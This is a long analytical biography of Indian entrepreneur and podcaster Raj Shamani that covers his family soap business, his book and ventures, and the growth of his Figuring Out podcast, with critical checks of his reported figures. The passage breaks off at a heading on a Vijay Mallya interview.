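# Raj Shamani: his businesses, his writing and speaking, and the Figuring Out podcast

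## Making and selling soap in Indore

Raj Shamani (born 29 July 1997) is an entrepreneur from Indore, in the central Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, whose first business sold dishwashing liquid. He hosts the interview show *Figuring Out with Raj Shamani*, which in November 2026 became the first podcast to reach 22 million subscribers on YouTube, according to the press release *Figuring Out with Raj Shamani becomes first podcast in the world* (Podnews, 2026). By 1 December it had 23 million, compared with 22.3 million for Steven Bartlett's *The Diary of a CEO* and 21.2 million for *The Joe Rogan Experience*, according to *Joe Rogan Dethroned on YouTube by Podcaster Half His Age* (Boykin-Patterson, 2026). Subscriber counts do not measure how many people watch a channel. YouTube's annual ranking uses watch time in the United States alone, and Rogan's show came second in it, behind *The MeidasTouch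 Podcast*. Shamani's company, Figuring Out Media, has nearly 200 employees, according to *How podcaster Raj Shamani surpassed Joe Rogan and Steven Bartlett on YouTube* (Sataua, 2026).

Soap and detergent are fast-moving consumer goods (FMCG), cheap household products that people buy often. The profit on each sale is small, so a seller depends on repeat customers. Indian accounts of such businesses count rupees (Rs) in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). They usually give a firm's size as its turnover, which is its total sales in a period before costs, so a firm with a large turnover may still make very little money. Hinglish, everyday speech that mixes Hindi and English, matters for Shamani's later career. He uses something close to it even abroad. His live interview in New York in 2026, South Asian Trailblazers' *Raj Shamani*, is mostly in English with moments of Hindi, according to its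 notes.

### The family trade

Shamani's family had made soap before he joined the business, and in 1990 his father launched a brand called Jadugar, Hindi for "magician". His father also traded in the chemicals that other manufacturers use to make soaps and detergents. The 2008 downturn hurt the family business, and Shamani started working in it at 16, after his father fell ill.

Accounts differ on what kind of business he joined. Sataua describes a chemical-trading firm, as does Business Insider India's *I have a dream of becoming a creative unicorn*, an interview where Shamani recalls selling detergent and dishwashing products "along with my dad". Kota Saumya (2021), in *Networking is crucial to success*, writes that he took over a family-run soap business with no idea how to run it. According to The Weekend Leader's *Viral Podcaster Raj Shamani’s Inspiring Journey From Selling Soaps to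 Viral Interview* (2025), his father's firm was already called Shamani Industries and made dishwashing liquid and surface cleaners, and Shamani's contribution was to sell them from a scooter in nearby towns.

IBTimes India's account gives Shamani's family the smallest role. It says he left school at 16 and applied for internships at some 60 companies, including Unilever, Tata and ITC. All of them turned him down, and he started a company from scratch. His father's only part in this account is lending him the first Rs 10,000.

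These accounts cannot all be right as they stand, though some of the differences are probably a matter of emphasis, since a new product line in an old family firm can look like a start-up or an inheritance depending on what the teller leaves out. The 1990 brand does count against the claim that he started from scratch. Shamani's product carried his father's brand name, and his father, who dealt in soap chemicals, presumably knew where to buy the ingredients and what they should cost. Shamani has since revisited the story himself, and according to the South Asian Trailblazers notes, he "resets the myth" of his origins.

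### Launching Jadugar Drop

The product was a dishwashing liquid called Jadugar Drop, though IBTimes India calls it Jadugar Dish Wash Gel. Sataua dates the Jadugar Drop name to somewhat after the first door-to-door sales. Sources date the launch to 2012 or 2013. The later year fits better with the rest of the story, because Shamani was 14 or 15 in 2012 and turned 16 at the end of July 2013.

Shamani told IBTimes India that, with no internship, he spent weeks standing outside kirana stores, the small neighbourhood groceries where most Indian households buy their soap, watching what people bought. He noticed customers choosing liquid gels over bars, so he decided to make a gel. He learned how to make it from YouTube videos and used Google to learn the basics of manufacturing and marketing, though he found the internet little help with a market plan. He may also have had some professional teaching,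 as a speaker biography from Entrepreneur India's *Startup Summit* mentions training in product development with the German chemical company BASF.

The Rs 10,000 from his father paid for a first batch of about 250 bottles of 500 ml each. He charged Rs 45 a bottle, almost 60% less than the established brands Vim and Pril, which cost Rs 110. He could charge less partly because he had no advertising to pay for and, at the start, no shopkeeper taking a cut.

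Shamani has stated a margin of 12–15% for the product, which means a Rs 45 bottle costs roughly Rs 38 to Rs 40 to supply. This fits the loan and the batch size, since Rs 10,000 spread over 250 bottles is Rs 40 each. But all of these figures seem to come from Shamani, so their agreement shows only that he tells the story consistently.

Shamani was an unknown teenager, so he gave away full-size bottles of his dishwashing liquid to persuade people to use it. Unlike a sachet, which is gone after one wash, half a litre lasts long enough for a household to get used to it and then run out. He told IBTimes India that he gave 100 bottles from the first batch to friends at his university and got 60 orders back. He also reached early buyers through his friends' mothers, who were the ones choosing the dish soap.

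Giving away bottles was an expensive way to start. The free ones used up about Rs 4,000 of the Rs 10,000 loan, and the remaining 150 would have brought in Rs 6,750 at full price, Rs 3,250 less than the loan. Profit on a bottle was between Rs 5.40 and Rs 6.75, so it took six or seven sales to cover each free one. Sixty single-bottle orders would have recovered less than a tenth of what the samples cost. The method works only if people reorder for months. They may well do that with dish soap, but no account gives a figure for repeat purchases, so we can't tell whether the giveaway paid off.

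### The reseller scheme

Selling through mothers grew into a network of resellers who sold to their neighbours in 17 housing societies, the managed apartment blocks and gated colonies where many urban Indian families live. The Entrepreneur India biography describes what looks like the same effort under the name "Auntyprenuer", a programme that trained more than 70 low-income women to sell the products where they lived.

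YourStory, an Indian outlet that covers start-ups, calls the scheme multi-level marketing, in which sellers earn from their own sales, the sales of people they recruit, and the sales of people those recruits bring in. But YourStory describes only a 25% reward on sales and mentions no payment for recruiting. Either the label is wrong and the women were ordinary resellers on commission, or the description is incomplete.

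The resellers' 25% share does not fit the published prices and margin. Five litres of the liquid, enough for ten bottles, would sell for Rs 450 at the bottle price, leaving the company Rs 337.50 after the resellers' share. At a margin of 12–15%, those five litres cost Rs 382.50 to Rs 396 to supply, so the company would lose Rs 45 to Rs 58.50 on each sale. However, five litres in one can need no small bottles, caps or labels, and the company would break even if this cut the cost of supply by 12–15%. The list price in the housing societies may also have been higher than Rs 45 a bottle, or the stated margin may be what remained after the resellers were paid. The published account is missing at least one figure, so this calculation is not evidence that the business lost money.

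The women's reward came to Rs 11.25 a bottle, so a reseller had to sell close to 90 bottles a month to make Rs 1,000. That is a lot of dish soap for one apartment block, which fits the biography's description of the programme's purpose as "side income".

Shamani says that, outside Indore, he went to places that bigger companies focused on less. He told Entrepreneur India that young founders concentrate on Mumbai and Bangalore, while he took low-priced products to villages and to the small towns that Indian marketers class as tier 3 and tier 4. The scooter mentioned in The Weekend Leader fits this account, as does the claim in IBTimes India of sales in 23 cities, though less well.

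### Shamani Industries and the Rs 200 crore figure

In 2015 Shamani's dishwashing venture merged with his father's chemical-trading business to form Shamani Industries. The date is not certain, because according to the Entrepreneur India biography, Shamani owned two small consumer-products companies in 2016 and merged with his father's firm "later". Profiles of him usually give a turnover of Rs 200 crore (two billion rupees) for the 2020 financial year, which ran from April 2019 to March 2020.

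The Rs 200 crore turnover covers the merged firm, including its chemical trading, so it does not measure how much soap Shamani sold. Unlike manufacturing, trading inflates turnover. A trader who buys chemicals for Rs 10,000 and sells them for Rs 10,300 adds Rs 10,300 to turnover but makes only Rs 300. To reach Rs 200 crore from dishwashing liquid alone, at Rs 45 a bottle, the company would have had to sell 44 million bottles in the year, or about 120,000 a day. The Weekend Leader does not separate trading from manufacturing. It describes a maker of dishwashing liquids and surface cleaners that reached Rs 200 crore through Shamani's hard work, so a reader would naturally assume the whole sum came from soap.

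The other published figures are far smaller. According to the Entrepreneur India biography, Shamani raised his father's company's turnover from Rs 90 lakh to Rs 9 crore within 24 months of the merger. If the merger happened in 2015, the firm reached Rs 9 crore in about 2017. It would then have had to grow another 22-fold in about three years, nearly tripling every year, to reach Rs 200 crore by March 2020. A later merger would leave even less time. The biography's figures may cover only household products and exclude trading, which would explain much of the gap, but the biography gives Rs 90 lakh as the turnover of his father's business.

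IBTimes India values the company at Rs 10 million (Rs 1 crore) when Shamani was 23. His date of birth puts that between July 2020 and July 2021, right after the year of the reported Rs 200 crore turnover. Trading firms can be worth little relative to their sales, but half a percent of one year's turnover would be very low for an operating business. Most likely, the two figures describe different things, perhaps the soap line and the whole family business, or one of them is imprecise.

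Audited accounts or a credit-rating report could verify the Rs 200 crore figure, but none seems to be public, perhaps because of the firm's legal form. KnowYourGST, a directory of Indian sales-tax registrations, lists a Shamani Industries in Madhya Pradesh as a proprietorship, a business that one person owns directly rather than through a company. Proprietorships do not file annual accounts with India's company registry. If this is the same firm, the lack of filings does not suggest a problem, but the figure still rests on what Shamani and his profilers have said. The safest reading is that he helped a small family trade grow considerably, and that soap is an unknown share of it.

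It is also unclear when he stopped running the firm from day to day. The IBTimes India profile describes him at 23 dividing his time between the chief executive's job and speaking engagements. In September 2021, aged 24, he told Kota Saumya that he wanted to share what he was learning "on a daily basis in my business", which sounds as if he still worked there. In the undated Business Insider India interview, given while he was still writing the book that came out in 2022, he said "I used to sell detergent". He probably stepped back around then, though the change may have been gradual. He said in the same interview that he first gave talks to improve the soap business, by telling people how Indian shops could be run better.

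## Turning business talks into an audience, a book and new companies

Shamani gave his talks on shopkeeping at local events, where he explained what Indian retailers could learn from Western ones, according to Business Insider India. The talks presumably also introduced him to people who might stock his soap. Speaking in person took too long, so he began making videos instead. He says he had no plan to become a content creator, but he then spent a couple of months on Instagram working out how to get more people to watch to the end.

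He also kept speaking in person. According to Entrepreneur India's speaker biography, he applied at 17 to a United Nations programme for youth representatives, which puts the application in 2014 or 2015. The biography does not mention whether he got in, but says he represented India in Vienna under UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency. Storyboard18, an Indian advertising and media news site, reports that he was once the youngest Indian to speak at the UN Youth Assembly.

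The same biography credits him with more than 200 speeches in 26 countries, including some at Jaguar Land Rover and the Indian companies TCS and Reliance. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, and this one gives no dates or venues to check, so the total is best treated as Shamani's own count. It also lists TED among his platforms, while Storyboard18 lists four talks at TEDx events, which local organisers run under licence from TED. In 2024 he addressed Prime Minister Narendra Modi at the National Creators Award, the Indian government's prize for online creators.

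### How he built a following

Shamani described his method to Business Insider India in three parts. A creator first has to know who he is, what his story is, and whether he wants to educate, inspire or entertain. He then has to get people to watch and make sure they leave "better and not worse". Finally, he has to "respect the platform", by which Shamani means adapting as Instagram and YouTube change, because good videos do not find an audience by themselves.

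This is sensible advice, but some of it is much easier to follow than the rest. A creator can see within hours whether people watched a video to the end. It is much harder to find out whether the video improved anyone's life, and Shamani did not explain how he would know. A creator who follows the numbers closely could easily end up making videos that hold attention but do little to improve viewers' lives.

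Shamani's following grew slowly at first. He says he took four years to reach 150,000 followers, or about 100 a day. He reached that number around 2020, so he must have started in about 2016, while he was still building the soap business. By the time of the interview, before his book came out in November 2022, he had one million Instagram followers, having gained them at least seven times as fast since 2020. Instagram was still his main audience, as he had only 272,000 YouTube subscribers. By June 2025, YouTube had overtaken it, with more than 11 million subscribers to Instagram's 3.7 million followers, according to Storyboard18.

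He could afford the slow start because he lived with his parents until he had 120,000 to 150,000 followers. He took no money from brands in those years. Many people who try to copy his method will need an income sooner.

### The first sponsor

In 2020 an advertising-technology company offered Shamani Rs 70,000 to promote it. He would have had to sell more than 10,000 bottles of his dishwashing liquid to make the same profit, based on the margin he has stated. He accepted, though he says he did not understand branded content at the time. Followers complained that the company was bad and asked why he was promoting it, and he stopped taking sponsors.

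More offers came after he passed 300,000 followers. By then he had a rule that he would promote only what he would have promoted for free. He also told Business Insider India that adverts have to fit the person in them. If he wears oversized T-shirts every day and then appears in a tight one, he said, viewers will know a brand has paid for it, and they won't buy it.

The rule is a reasonable response to the complaints, but nobody else can check what he would have promoted unpaid, and a product he likes can still be wrong for his followers. This matters most with financial products. Shamani said in the same interview that he wanted to concentrate on a core of one lakh followers and make them "financially free", and that a creator should treat followers like a younger brother. His later partners, according to Storyboard18, include the stockbroker Angel One, the insurance marketplace Policybazaar,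 the investment app Groww and the cryptocurrency exchange CoinDCX. These companies earn more when more people trade, invest or buy insurance, which is not always in his followers' interest.

He still endorses products. In October 2026 he became brand ambassador for ClearZorb, from the nutrition brand Miduty, according to Hindustan Times' *ClearZorb Announces Raj Shamani as Brand Ambassador* (2026).

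### *Build, Don't Talk*

Shamani's *Build, Don't Talk: Things You Wish You Were Taught in School* came out in November 2022 from Ebury Press, an imprint of Penguin. Penguin India lists it as a 224-page paperback at Rs 250. Its premise is that schools teach people to run in the race but not to win it, and that young adults then feel stupid when in fact they "just don't know how to work the system". Goodreads lists the missing subjects as selling, building relationships, negotiating, looking after one's mental health, networking and personal finance. Networking was already a favourite theme of Shamani's, and he had told Kota Saumya in 2021 that it was crucial to success.

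BookBlabber's *Build, Don't Talk Review* quotes Shamani's admission on page 11 of the book: "I hired a ghostwriter to write this book for me." He adds that he cares only about his thoughts reaching the reader, and says the book is another source of income alongside speaking and consulting. Most chapters are three to five pages long and draw on stories from his career. The show notes of Figuring Out with Raj Shamani advertise English and Hindi editions.

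The advice in *Build, Don't Talk* closest to its title is to stop preparing and begin. Upstox's *7 bold lessons from Build, Don't Talk by Raj Shamani* (2025), a stockbroker's list of quotations, includes the lines "Stop spending days and weeks researching" and "Just start." Shamani's career supports this only in part. His first batch of soap was small, so if it had failed, he would have lost little money and learned more than from another month of planning. But he made it only after weeks of watching shoppers outside grocery shops. House of X, the company he was starting around the time the book came out, takes five or six months to choose a product. The advice is good when a first attempt costs little and the person already knows roughly what customers want. A few weeks of research is worthwhile for someone about to put their savings into stock.

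Upstox also lists the advice to become "at least 1% better than 99% of the people around you". It files this under "Be 1% better daily", which is a different idea, because anyone can try to make a habit of improving by 1% a day, but by definition very few people can be better than 99% of others.

Reviews of the book were mixed. BookBlabber gave it three hearts out of five, calling it engaging enough to finish in one sitting but with "nothing new" in it, and advised readers to be somewhat skeptical of its suggestions. On Goodreads, 538 readers have given it an average of about 3.7 out of five. About 58% gave it four or five stars and 15% gave it one or two. One of the earliest Goodreads reviewers, in December 2022, began by asking who the book is for. Blinkist's *Build, Don't Talk Book Summary*, which reduces the book to four ideas and 14 minutes, has a higher rating of 4.1, but from only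 71 users, who were rating the summary rather than the book.

It is unclear how many copies the book has sold, as neither Shamani nor Penguin seems to have published a figure. It appears to be his only book so far, as Goodreads lists no other under his name.

### House of X

Shamani told Business Insider India that he dreamed of becoming a "creative unicorn" (a unicorn is a start-up worth at least a billion dollars). His plans included a clothing line and a company that would sell to other businesses. The latter was probably House of X, which helps online creators launch their own direct-to-consumer (D2C) brands, which sell mainly through their own websites rather than in shops.

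He announced the company in April 2023 in a press release, which The Week published as *Building a Brand Beyond the Gram* (2023). He said he started it because most content creators, himself included, "come with an expiration date", while a product can go on selling after its creator falls out of fashion. He founded it with Neeraj Kumawat, its chief technology officer, who had experience in e-commerce. The investors included the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Lumikai and the founders of several well-known Indian companies, among them the stockbroker Zerodha and the consumer-goods brand Mamaearth. The company did not disclose how much they invested. The press release dates the company to 2023, while Lightspeed's *House of X* gives 2022 for both its founding and Lightspeed's first investment.

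The press release promised creators a brand in seven days, but the whole process takes about seven months, according to an interview with Shamani that Storyboard18 reported in January 2024. House of X first studies sales data from Amazon and from trading platforms for small businesses, picks a product, and works out how to make it different from what is already on sale. This takes five to six months. The company then spends about a month finding a creator whose audience is likely to want the product. The seven days start after that, and at the end of them the website opens for advance orders. House of X handles sourcing, marketing and operations, and the creator tells the story.

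Shamani's example was a kitchen brand, YFL Home. House of X wanted to sell to home cooks and concluded that these cooks most wanted to hear their families compare their food to a restaurant's. It then looked for a creator who already promised this and found the chef Sanjyot Keer, who had started his YouTube channel, Your Food Lab, on that idea seven years earlier.

House of X sells products through creators whose followers already trust them. Shamani sold soap in Indore in much the same way, though on a far smaller scale, through women whose neighbours trusted them.

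The first brand was Blanko, a perfume made with the rapper King. According to Lumikai, it sold 10,000 units in four days without paid advertising, helped by a launch video with 3.7 million views. One unit sold for every 370 views is a good result for unpaid promotion, but Lumikai is an investor in the company and had good reason to publicise a strong start.

Shamani's own figure for the launch is much lower, and one of the two must be wrong. Storyboard18 quotes him as saying that the company sold Rs 1,50,000 (Rs 150,000) worth of stock in the first 45 days. For Lumikai's 10,000 units, that would be Rs 15 each, far too little for a bottle of perfume. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the interview or its transcription. If he meant Rs 1.5 crore, the price would be up to Rs 1,500 a unit, which is at least plausible.

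He also claimed that more than 30% of Blanko's customers came back, compared with 15% for the fragrance industry, and that buyers returned fewer than 10% of the products. These numbers are encouraging if they held up, but he also said that testing a product with customers takes 18 months, and House of X had been announced only nine months earlier. He was also promoting Blanko to his own audience. The show notes for his interview with Aakash Anand of the perfume and personal-care brand Bellavita include a code for 10% off.

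In January 2024, House of X had two brands, far short of its stated goal of helping one million creators and businesses within five years. Shamani said he had spoken to 100 creators and had 20 launches in preparation, but wanted to stay with the two brands for another year to understand the business better. This was probably wise, though it makes the original target seem intended for publicity.

He argued in the same interview that a creator does not need a huge audience, and mentioned a yoga teacher in Chennai with 50,000 followers who earns more than Rs 8 crore a year, or over Rs 1,600 per follower. She teaches women in the United States after pregnancy, so unlike most Indian creators with 50,000 followers, she has a specific service to sell and customers who can pay American prices.

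### Cüraa

Cüraa, which makes kitchen appliances and tools for Indian cooking, is the best-documented business to come out of this circle. Its founders are Keer and Kumawat, not Shamani, and Kumawat is chief executive. It launched in September 2024. The overlap in people and products suggests that Cüraa grew out of YFL Home, which Storyboard18 described in 2023 as a House of X brand, but the reports on Cüraa's funding do not mention House of X.

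In August 2026 Cüraa raised Rs 40 crore from investors led by 3one4 Capital, according to Entrepreneur India's *Chef Sanjyot Keer’s Kitchen Brand Cüraa Raises INR 40 Cr* (2026). Lumikai, which had backed House of X, took part as an existing investor. By then Cüraa had served more than three lakh households, and its monthly net revenue had grown 25-fold since the launch, though probably from a small base. It was adding 25,000 to 30,000 customers a month, according to D2C Insider Pulse's *Cüraa Raises Rs 40 Cr in Series A Led by 3one4 Capital*. At that rate it would take only 10 to 12 months to reach three lakh, about half the time Cüraa had been selling, so growth had clearly sped up. A creator's following may have helped the brand start, but by then Amazon brought in the largest share of sales.

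Shamani is a strategic adviser to Cüraa, and D2C Insider Pulse describes his role as consumer reach, brand amplification and strategy. It is unclear from the reports whether he owns shares in Cüraa or how much of its growth came from his help.

### Figuring Out Academy and startup investments

Shamani also founded Figuring Out Academy. Chavan (2023), reviewing Shamani's book *Build, Don't Talk*, calls the academy "highly acclaimed", but there seem to be no published figures on how many people it has taught or how they fared afterwards.

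His startup investments are just as hard to assess. He told Business Insider India that he had begun investing in "a lot of startups", and Storyboard18 confirms that he backs early-stage companies but doesn't name any. Assessing his record would require the sums, the dates and the failed investments as well as the names, because most young companies fail and investors prefer to talk about those that survive.

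He has had better access to experienced founders than most small investors because he interviews them. According to Sataua, some of his biggest business decisions came from guests on his podcast, and she cites his interview with the founders of Mamaearth. They were also among the investors in House of X.

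## Producing and growing the Figuring Out podcast

Shamani started podcasting to meet people he could learn from. He told Sataua that he had no capital, no connections and no access to anyone who could teach him business. "Initially it was selfish, I just wanted to learn," he said. His first podcast lasted only a few days, and another ended because he could not find guests.

Shamani began recording *Figuring Out* in his bedroom in Indore, with a blanket over his head because the room echoed. According to the notes for his interview with South Asian Trailblazers, he turned Rs 15,000 into a global media platform, though they give no details of how he spent it. He may well have lacked famous friends and money of his own, but by late 2020 he already had about 150,000 followers online, and the family firm had reportedly just turned over Rs 200 crore.

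Sataua dates the podcast's launch to December 2020, while Podnews' *Bartlett's crown snatched* (2026), Boykin-Patterson and South Asian Trailblazers all give 2021. December 2020 is probably right, because Sataua interviewed Shamani and gives a specific month. A December launch would also explain the 2021 date, since nearly all the early episodes would have come out that year.

### Format and output

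Each episode is a long interview, usually with one guest. On the show's Apple Podcasts page, *Raj Shamani's Figuring Out*, Shamani calls it a "Candid Conversations University" featuring the "Top 1% in India". Episodes from April 2026 run from just over an hour to two hours and 35 minutes. In about two weeks that month, he covered protein in the Indian diet, snakes and tigers, making money with AI, the saree trade, the value of a college degree, and poverty. The show still covers business regularly, but now as one of many subjects.

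Shamani mostly speaks Hinglish with Indian guests, which is how many of his viewers talk at home and at work. This makes the show hard to follow for most foreigners and for Indians who don't speak Hindi.

The company publishes about 150 episodes a year, according to Sataua, and Shamani's episode numbering is consistent with that. Number 209 came out on 1 June 2024, number 495 on 11 April 2026, and number 583, with OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, on 3 November 2026, a steady rate of about 155 a year. The first 209 episodes took about three and a half years, or roughly 60 a year, so his pace has more than doubled. By comparison, Steven Bartlett's *The Diary of a CEO* published 87 full-length videos in the first ten months of 2026, or about 104 a year, according to Podnews' *The Diary Of A CEO becomes the most-subscribed podcast* (2026).

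### From a question to a finished episode

Shamani says his team treats each conversation as a product that should solve a problem for the audience. He told Sataua that the team was competing for "the most valuable question", not the most famous guest. House of X similarly chooses a product before it looks for a creator to sell it. The podcast can't always choose the question before the guest, though. When the president of France agrees to an interview, the team presumably accepts and works out the questions afterwards.

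The team uses AI to study its audience's interests, pick topics and vet possible guests. It also takes guest suggestions through a form that Shamani links in the episode notes. Once the team has chosen a guest, it uses AI to prepare a research brief of 30 to 40 pages, with roughly 100 suggested questions.

The list of 100 questions is better understood as a stock for Shamani to choose from, because asking them all in a two-hour conversation would leave little more than a minute for each question and its answer. The episode on protein has 17 chapters between its introduction and its close. They average about seven minutes each, and most have a question as their title. Shamani says he leaves the calculations behind once the camera is on, because he needs to be "the most human version" of himself.

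The team records about 200 episodes a year and discards one in four. This is expensive because each discarded interview has already taken a brief, a recording session and a guest's time, but it lets the company avoid releasing a dull conversation just because it has paid for it. Shamani has not explained who decides which interviews to discard, or on what grounds. The decision could depend on how interesting or accurate the interview was, or on how well the team expected it to perform.

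### Testing what viewers respond to

Figuring Out Media has a ten-person experimentation team, backed by AI agents, that studies what makes people click, watch and subscribe. In one experiment, the team placed a request to subscribe immediately after an episode's trailer. One view in 232 led to a new subscription with the request, compared with one in 537 without it, making the rate about 2.3 times as high.

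The company has not published how many episodes it compared, or how it chose which ones got the prompt. The number of episodes matters more here than the number of views, because episodes differ a lot in who watches them. If every view were independent, a million views of each version would be enough, since chance would shift the totals by only a hundred or so subscribers. But a famous guest brings in new viewers who could subscribe, while a routine episode mostly reaches existing subscribers. A few famous guests in the group with the prompt could produce much of the difference.

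Timing could also make the comparison misleading. If the team started using the prompt one month and compared the new episodes with older ones, the result would include the effects of everything else that changed in between. Randomly choosing which new episodes got the prompt would solve both problems. The team may have done this, but it hasn't said so. It is also unclear whether the other episodes had no prompt at all or only a later one. Inquisitr's *Raj Shamani's Figuring Out passes Joe Rogan as YouTube's most-subscribed podcast* (2026) describes them as lacking the prompt "there", which suggests they may have had one later.

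I would still be surprised if the prompt had no effect, as asking people just after a trailer has caught their interest is sensible.

In the April 2026 episodes, though, the introduction lasts about three minutes and presumably includes the trailer. Someone who subscribes during the introduction has not yet heard any of the interview, so the prompt to subscribe can add subscribers without increasing watch time.

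Viewers also left more often when Shamani talked more than his guest in the first seven minutes, so he now starts with something brief and leaves most of the talking to the guest. This change is easy to make and probably a good one, but his talking may not have driven viewers away. A host also talks more when a guest is shy or gives short answers, and viewers might leave such an interview anyway.

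The team also added a closing question about what the guest had personally sacrificed for success. By Shamani's account in Inquisitr, which produces its stories with AI tools, WhatsApp's share of episode sharing then rose from 13% to about 27%. People may well be more inclined to send a friend a personal confession than a business tip. But Shamani gave no totals, so WhatsApp's share could have risen because people shared less through other apps. The show also promotes its own WhatsApp channel, which could have raised the share too. None of the five April 2026 episodes with full chapter lists has a closing chapter on that subject, so the team either introduced the question later or doesn't always use it.

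### Dubbing and viewers abroad

Auto-dubbing software translates the speech in a video and adds a synthetic voice track in another language. Viewers can hear the same video in different languages, and all their views and subscriptions go to one channel. Before auto-dubbing, a creator who wanted a Spanish audience usually had to pay for a translation and often ran a separate Spanish channel, which started with no subscribers.

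Shamani credits auto-dubbing with helping the show grow abroad. In an interview with the business magazine Inc., quoted by Inquisitr, he said the company could suddenly "cater to anyone in the world in any language". In practice, the company distributes its conversations in Hindi, English and Spanish, according to Sataua. It also cuts clips for particular countries, regions and American states, using the few minutes of a long interview that are most relevant to viewers there.

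Shamani told Sataua that the share of his audience outside India had risen from roughly 3% to 22%, with a surprise jump in Australia. The company's press release, published by Podnews, applies the 22% to YouTube subscribers, which would be about 4.8 million of the channel's 22 million. Neither account includes a date for the 3% figure. If that was the share at the start of 2026, when the channel had about 14 million subscribers, more than half of the eight million it added that year live outside India.

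Dubbing probably explains part of this rise, but the published figures can't show how much. They are based on where subscribers live, so an Indian family in Melbourne that watches in Hinglish counts as foreign. Bartlett's show comes out in more than 20 languages, and his company measures dubbing more directly. It found that 23.3% of his channel's views from January to October 2026 were on audio tracks in languages other than English, according to Podnews. A similar figure for Shamani's dubbed tracks would settle the question, and YouTube gives channel owners the data.

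### The race for subscribers

Shamani had 272,000 YouTube subscribers shortly before his book came out in November 2022, and more than 11 million in June 2025. His company says he added eight million during 2026, which would mean he started that year with about 14 million. South Asian Trailblazers reported 15 million in June 2026. He had passed 22 million by 13 November and had 23 million by 30 November. By these figures, he gained about one million subscribers in the first half of 2026 and eight million in the next five months. The June figure may already have been out of date, in which case his growth was steadier.

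The subscribe prompt probably doesn't account for most of this. Even at one subscriber for every 232 views, gaining eight million subscribers would take almost 1.9 billion views, and South Asian Trailblazers put the show's views at 400 million a year. Either viewing rose several-fold during 2026, or most people subscribed in some other way, such as after seeing a short clip. Bartlett's channel gained about 7.1 million subscribers from 1.03 billion views in ten months, or one for every 145 views, so Shamani's rate with the prompt is not unusually high. The two rates are only roughly comparable because Bartlett's covers his whole channel, including short videos.

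Shamani's lead over Bartlett was narrow at first. On 13 November, Podnews counted 22.1 million subscribers for Shamani, 21.9 million for Bartlett and 21.1 million for Rogan. YouTube rounds public counts of this size to multiples of 100,000.

Less than two weeks earlier, Bartlett had announced that his show had the most subscribers of any on YouTube's podcast charts, with 21.3 million subscribers on 1 November. Shamani may already have been ahead. He gained about 900,000 subscribers between 13 and 30 November, and if he had been growing as fast earlier in the month, he would have had about 21.5 million on 1 November. Bartlett's company compared only shows in YouTube's top 100 podcast chart for the United States, which could easily have left out a show with a mostly Indian audience.

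### Why other rankings look so different

Shamani leads in subscribers worldwide and on Spotify in India, but not in the American rankings.

| Measure | Shamani | Bartlett | Rogan |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube subscribers worldwide, about 1 December 2026 | 23 million | 22.3 million | 21.2 million |
| Spotify in India, 2025 | 1st | Below Shamani | Below Shamani |
| YouTube watch time in the US, 2025 | Outside the top 10 | 10th | 1st |
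| Edison survey of US podcast users, third quarter of 2026 | Outside the top 20 | 16th | 1st |

The Spotify result comes from Storyboard18's *Raj Shamani becomes India’s No. 1 podcaster, beats Joe Rogan, global heavyweights* (2025), which reports that Shamani announced it on Instagram with a screenshot of the top ten. Worldwide, Bartlett came second on Spotify that year, and Rogan has led its annual list for six years. The winner therefore depended on which country's listeners Spotify counted.

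YouTube's annual ranking counts only American watch time and excludes clips and Shorts (YouTube's short vertical videos), according to Sounds Profitable's *YouTube Wraps its 20th Anniversary Year With a New Feature Announcement*. Most of the watch time on Shamani's videos comes from India, so it doesn't count. He has only about five million subscribers outside India, and the number in the United States must be much lower.

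Edison Research, an American survey company, ranks podcasts by asking people which ones they listened to or watched in the past week. Its results for the third quarter of 2026 appeared under the wrong quarter's heading, as Podnews' *The Top 50 Podcasts in the US for Q4 2025* (2026). An earlier Podnews release with the same title reports that, for the actual fourth quarter of 2025, Edison interviewed 5,044 weekly podcast users aged 13 and over in the United States, in English or Spanish. Because the survey covers only people in the United States, audiences in India do not affect the ranking.

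The differences have causes besides geography. A subscriber stays in the total until they cancel, even if they never watch again, while watch time and weekly reach count only activity within a given period. YouTube subscriber counts also understate Rogan's audience. His show was exclusive to Spotify from 2020 until 2024, and he has more than 18 million followers there, according to Inquisitr.

Shamani's company also says the show gets 1.4 billion views a month "across platforms". His main YouTube channel has had only about 2.7 billion views in total, so most of the monthly views must come from elsewhere, presumably from short clips on Instagram and the company's other channels. A few seconds of a clip can count as a view, so the monthly figure is a poor measure of how many people watch a full two-hour interview. Total worldwide watch time would be the most useful figure for comparing the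 three shows, but the company does not seem to have published it.

### The company behind the show

Figuring Out Media has nearly 200 employees, more than one for each episode it publishes in a year. Many of them presumably work on clips, dubbing and sales. The company told Sataua that its revenue grew 176% in 2025 and another 200% so far in 2026. Together, these increases would put revenue at about 8.3 times its 2024 level, but the company gave no amount for any year. It is unclear whether the 2026 figure compares the year so far with all of 2025 or with the same months of 2025.

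Some of the money comes from sponsors. The company's press release lists Levi's and the computer maker ASUS as partners, and the April 2026 episode notes link to ASUS laptops, the delivery app Porter and the travel-booking site Goibibo. The notes also promote the company's own products, including a "Figuring Out AI Community".

That link appears with an interview about earning money with AI with Vaibhav Sisinty, founder of the education company GrowthSchool. South Asian Trailblazers lists GrowthSchool among Shamani's investments, along with Classplus, Wint Wealth and Neko Health. The episode notes don't mention a stake in GrowthSchool, which viewers would want to know about when deciding whether to trust the business advice. Shamani may have disclosed it on air or invested later.

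In October 2026 Shamani signed with WME, a large American talent agency, to support the show's expansion. Bartlett had signed with WME in January 2025 to expand his podcast and personal brand in the United States and elsewhere (Mobile Marketing Magazine, *Steven Bartlett signs with WME for global representation*, 2025). An agency can introduce Shamani to American sponsors and guests, who may know little about an Indian show despite its subscriber count. He says he wants to turn *Figuring Out* into a "global media institution", and he will need a much larger audience abroad to do so, because 78% of its subscribers are still in India.

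## Choosing, questioning and editing guests

Shamani's guests have changed along with his ambitions. He built the show on conversations about business and personal growth, with guests including Indian founders such as those behind Mamaearth. By June 2025 he had also interviewed Bill Gates and the Bollywood actor Kartik Aaryan, according to Storyboard18. His 2026 guests include French President Emmanuel Macron, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, the business commentator Scott Galloway and Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to his company's press release on Podnews.

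Famous guests bring new viewers, but they have usually answered the obvious questions many times, and they can go to another show if they expect to dislike the interview. Viewers know only what the show tells them about little-known guests, so an invitation works as a recommendation. Shamani had problems with both kinds of guest in 2025.

### The Vijay Mallya interview

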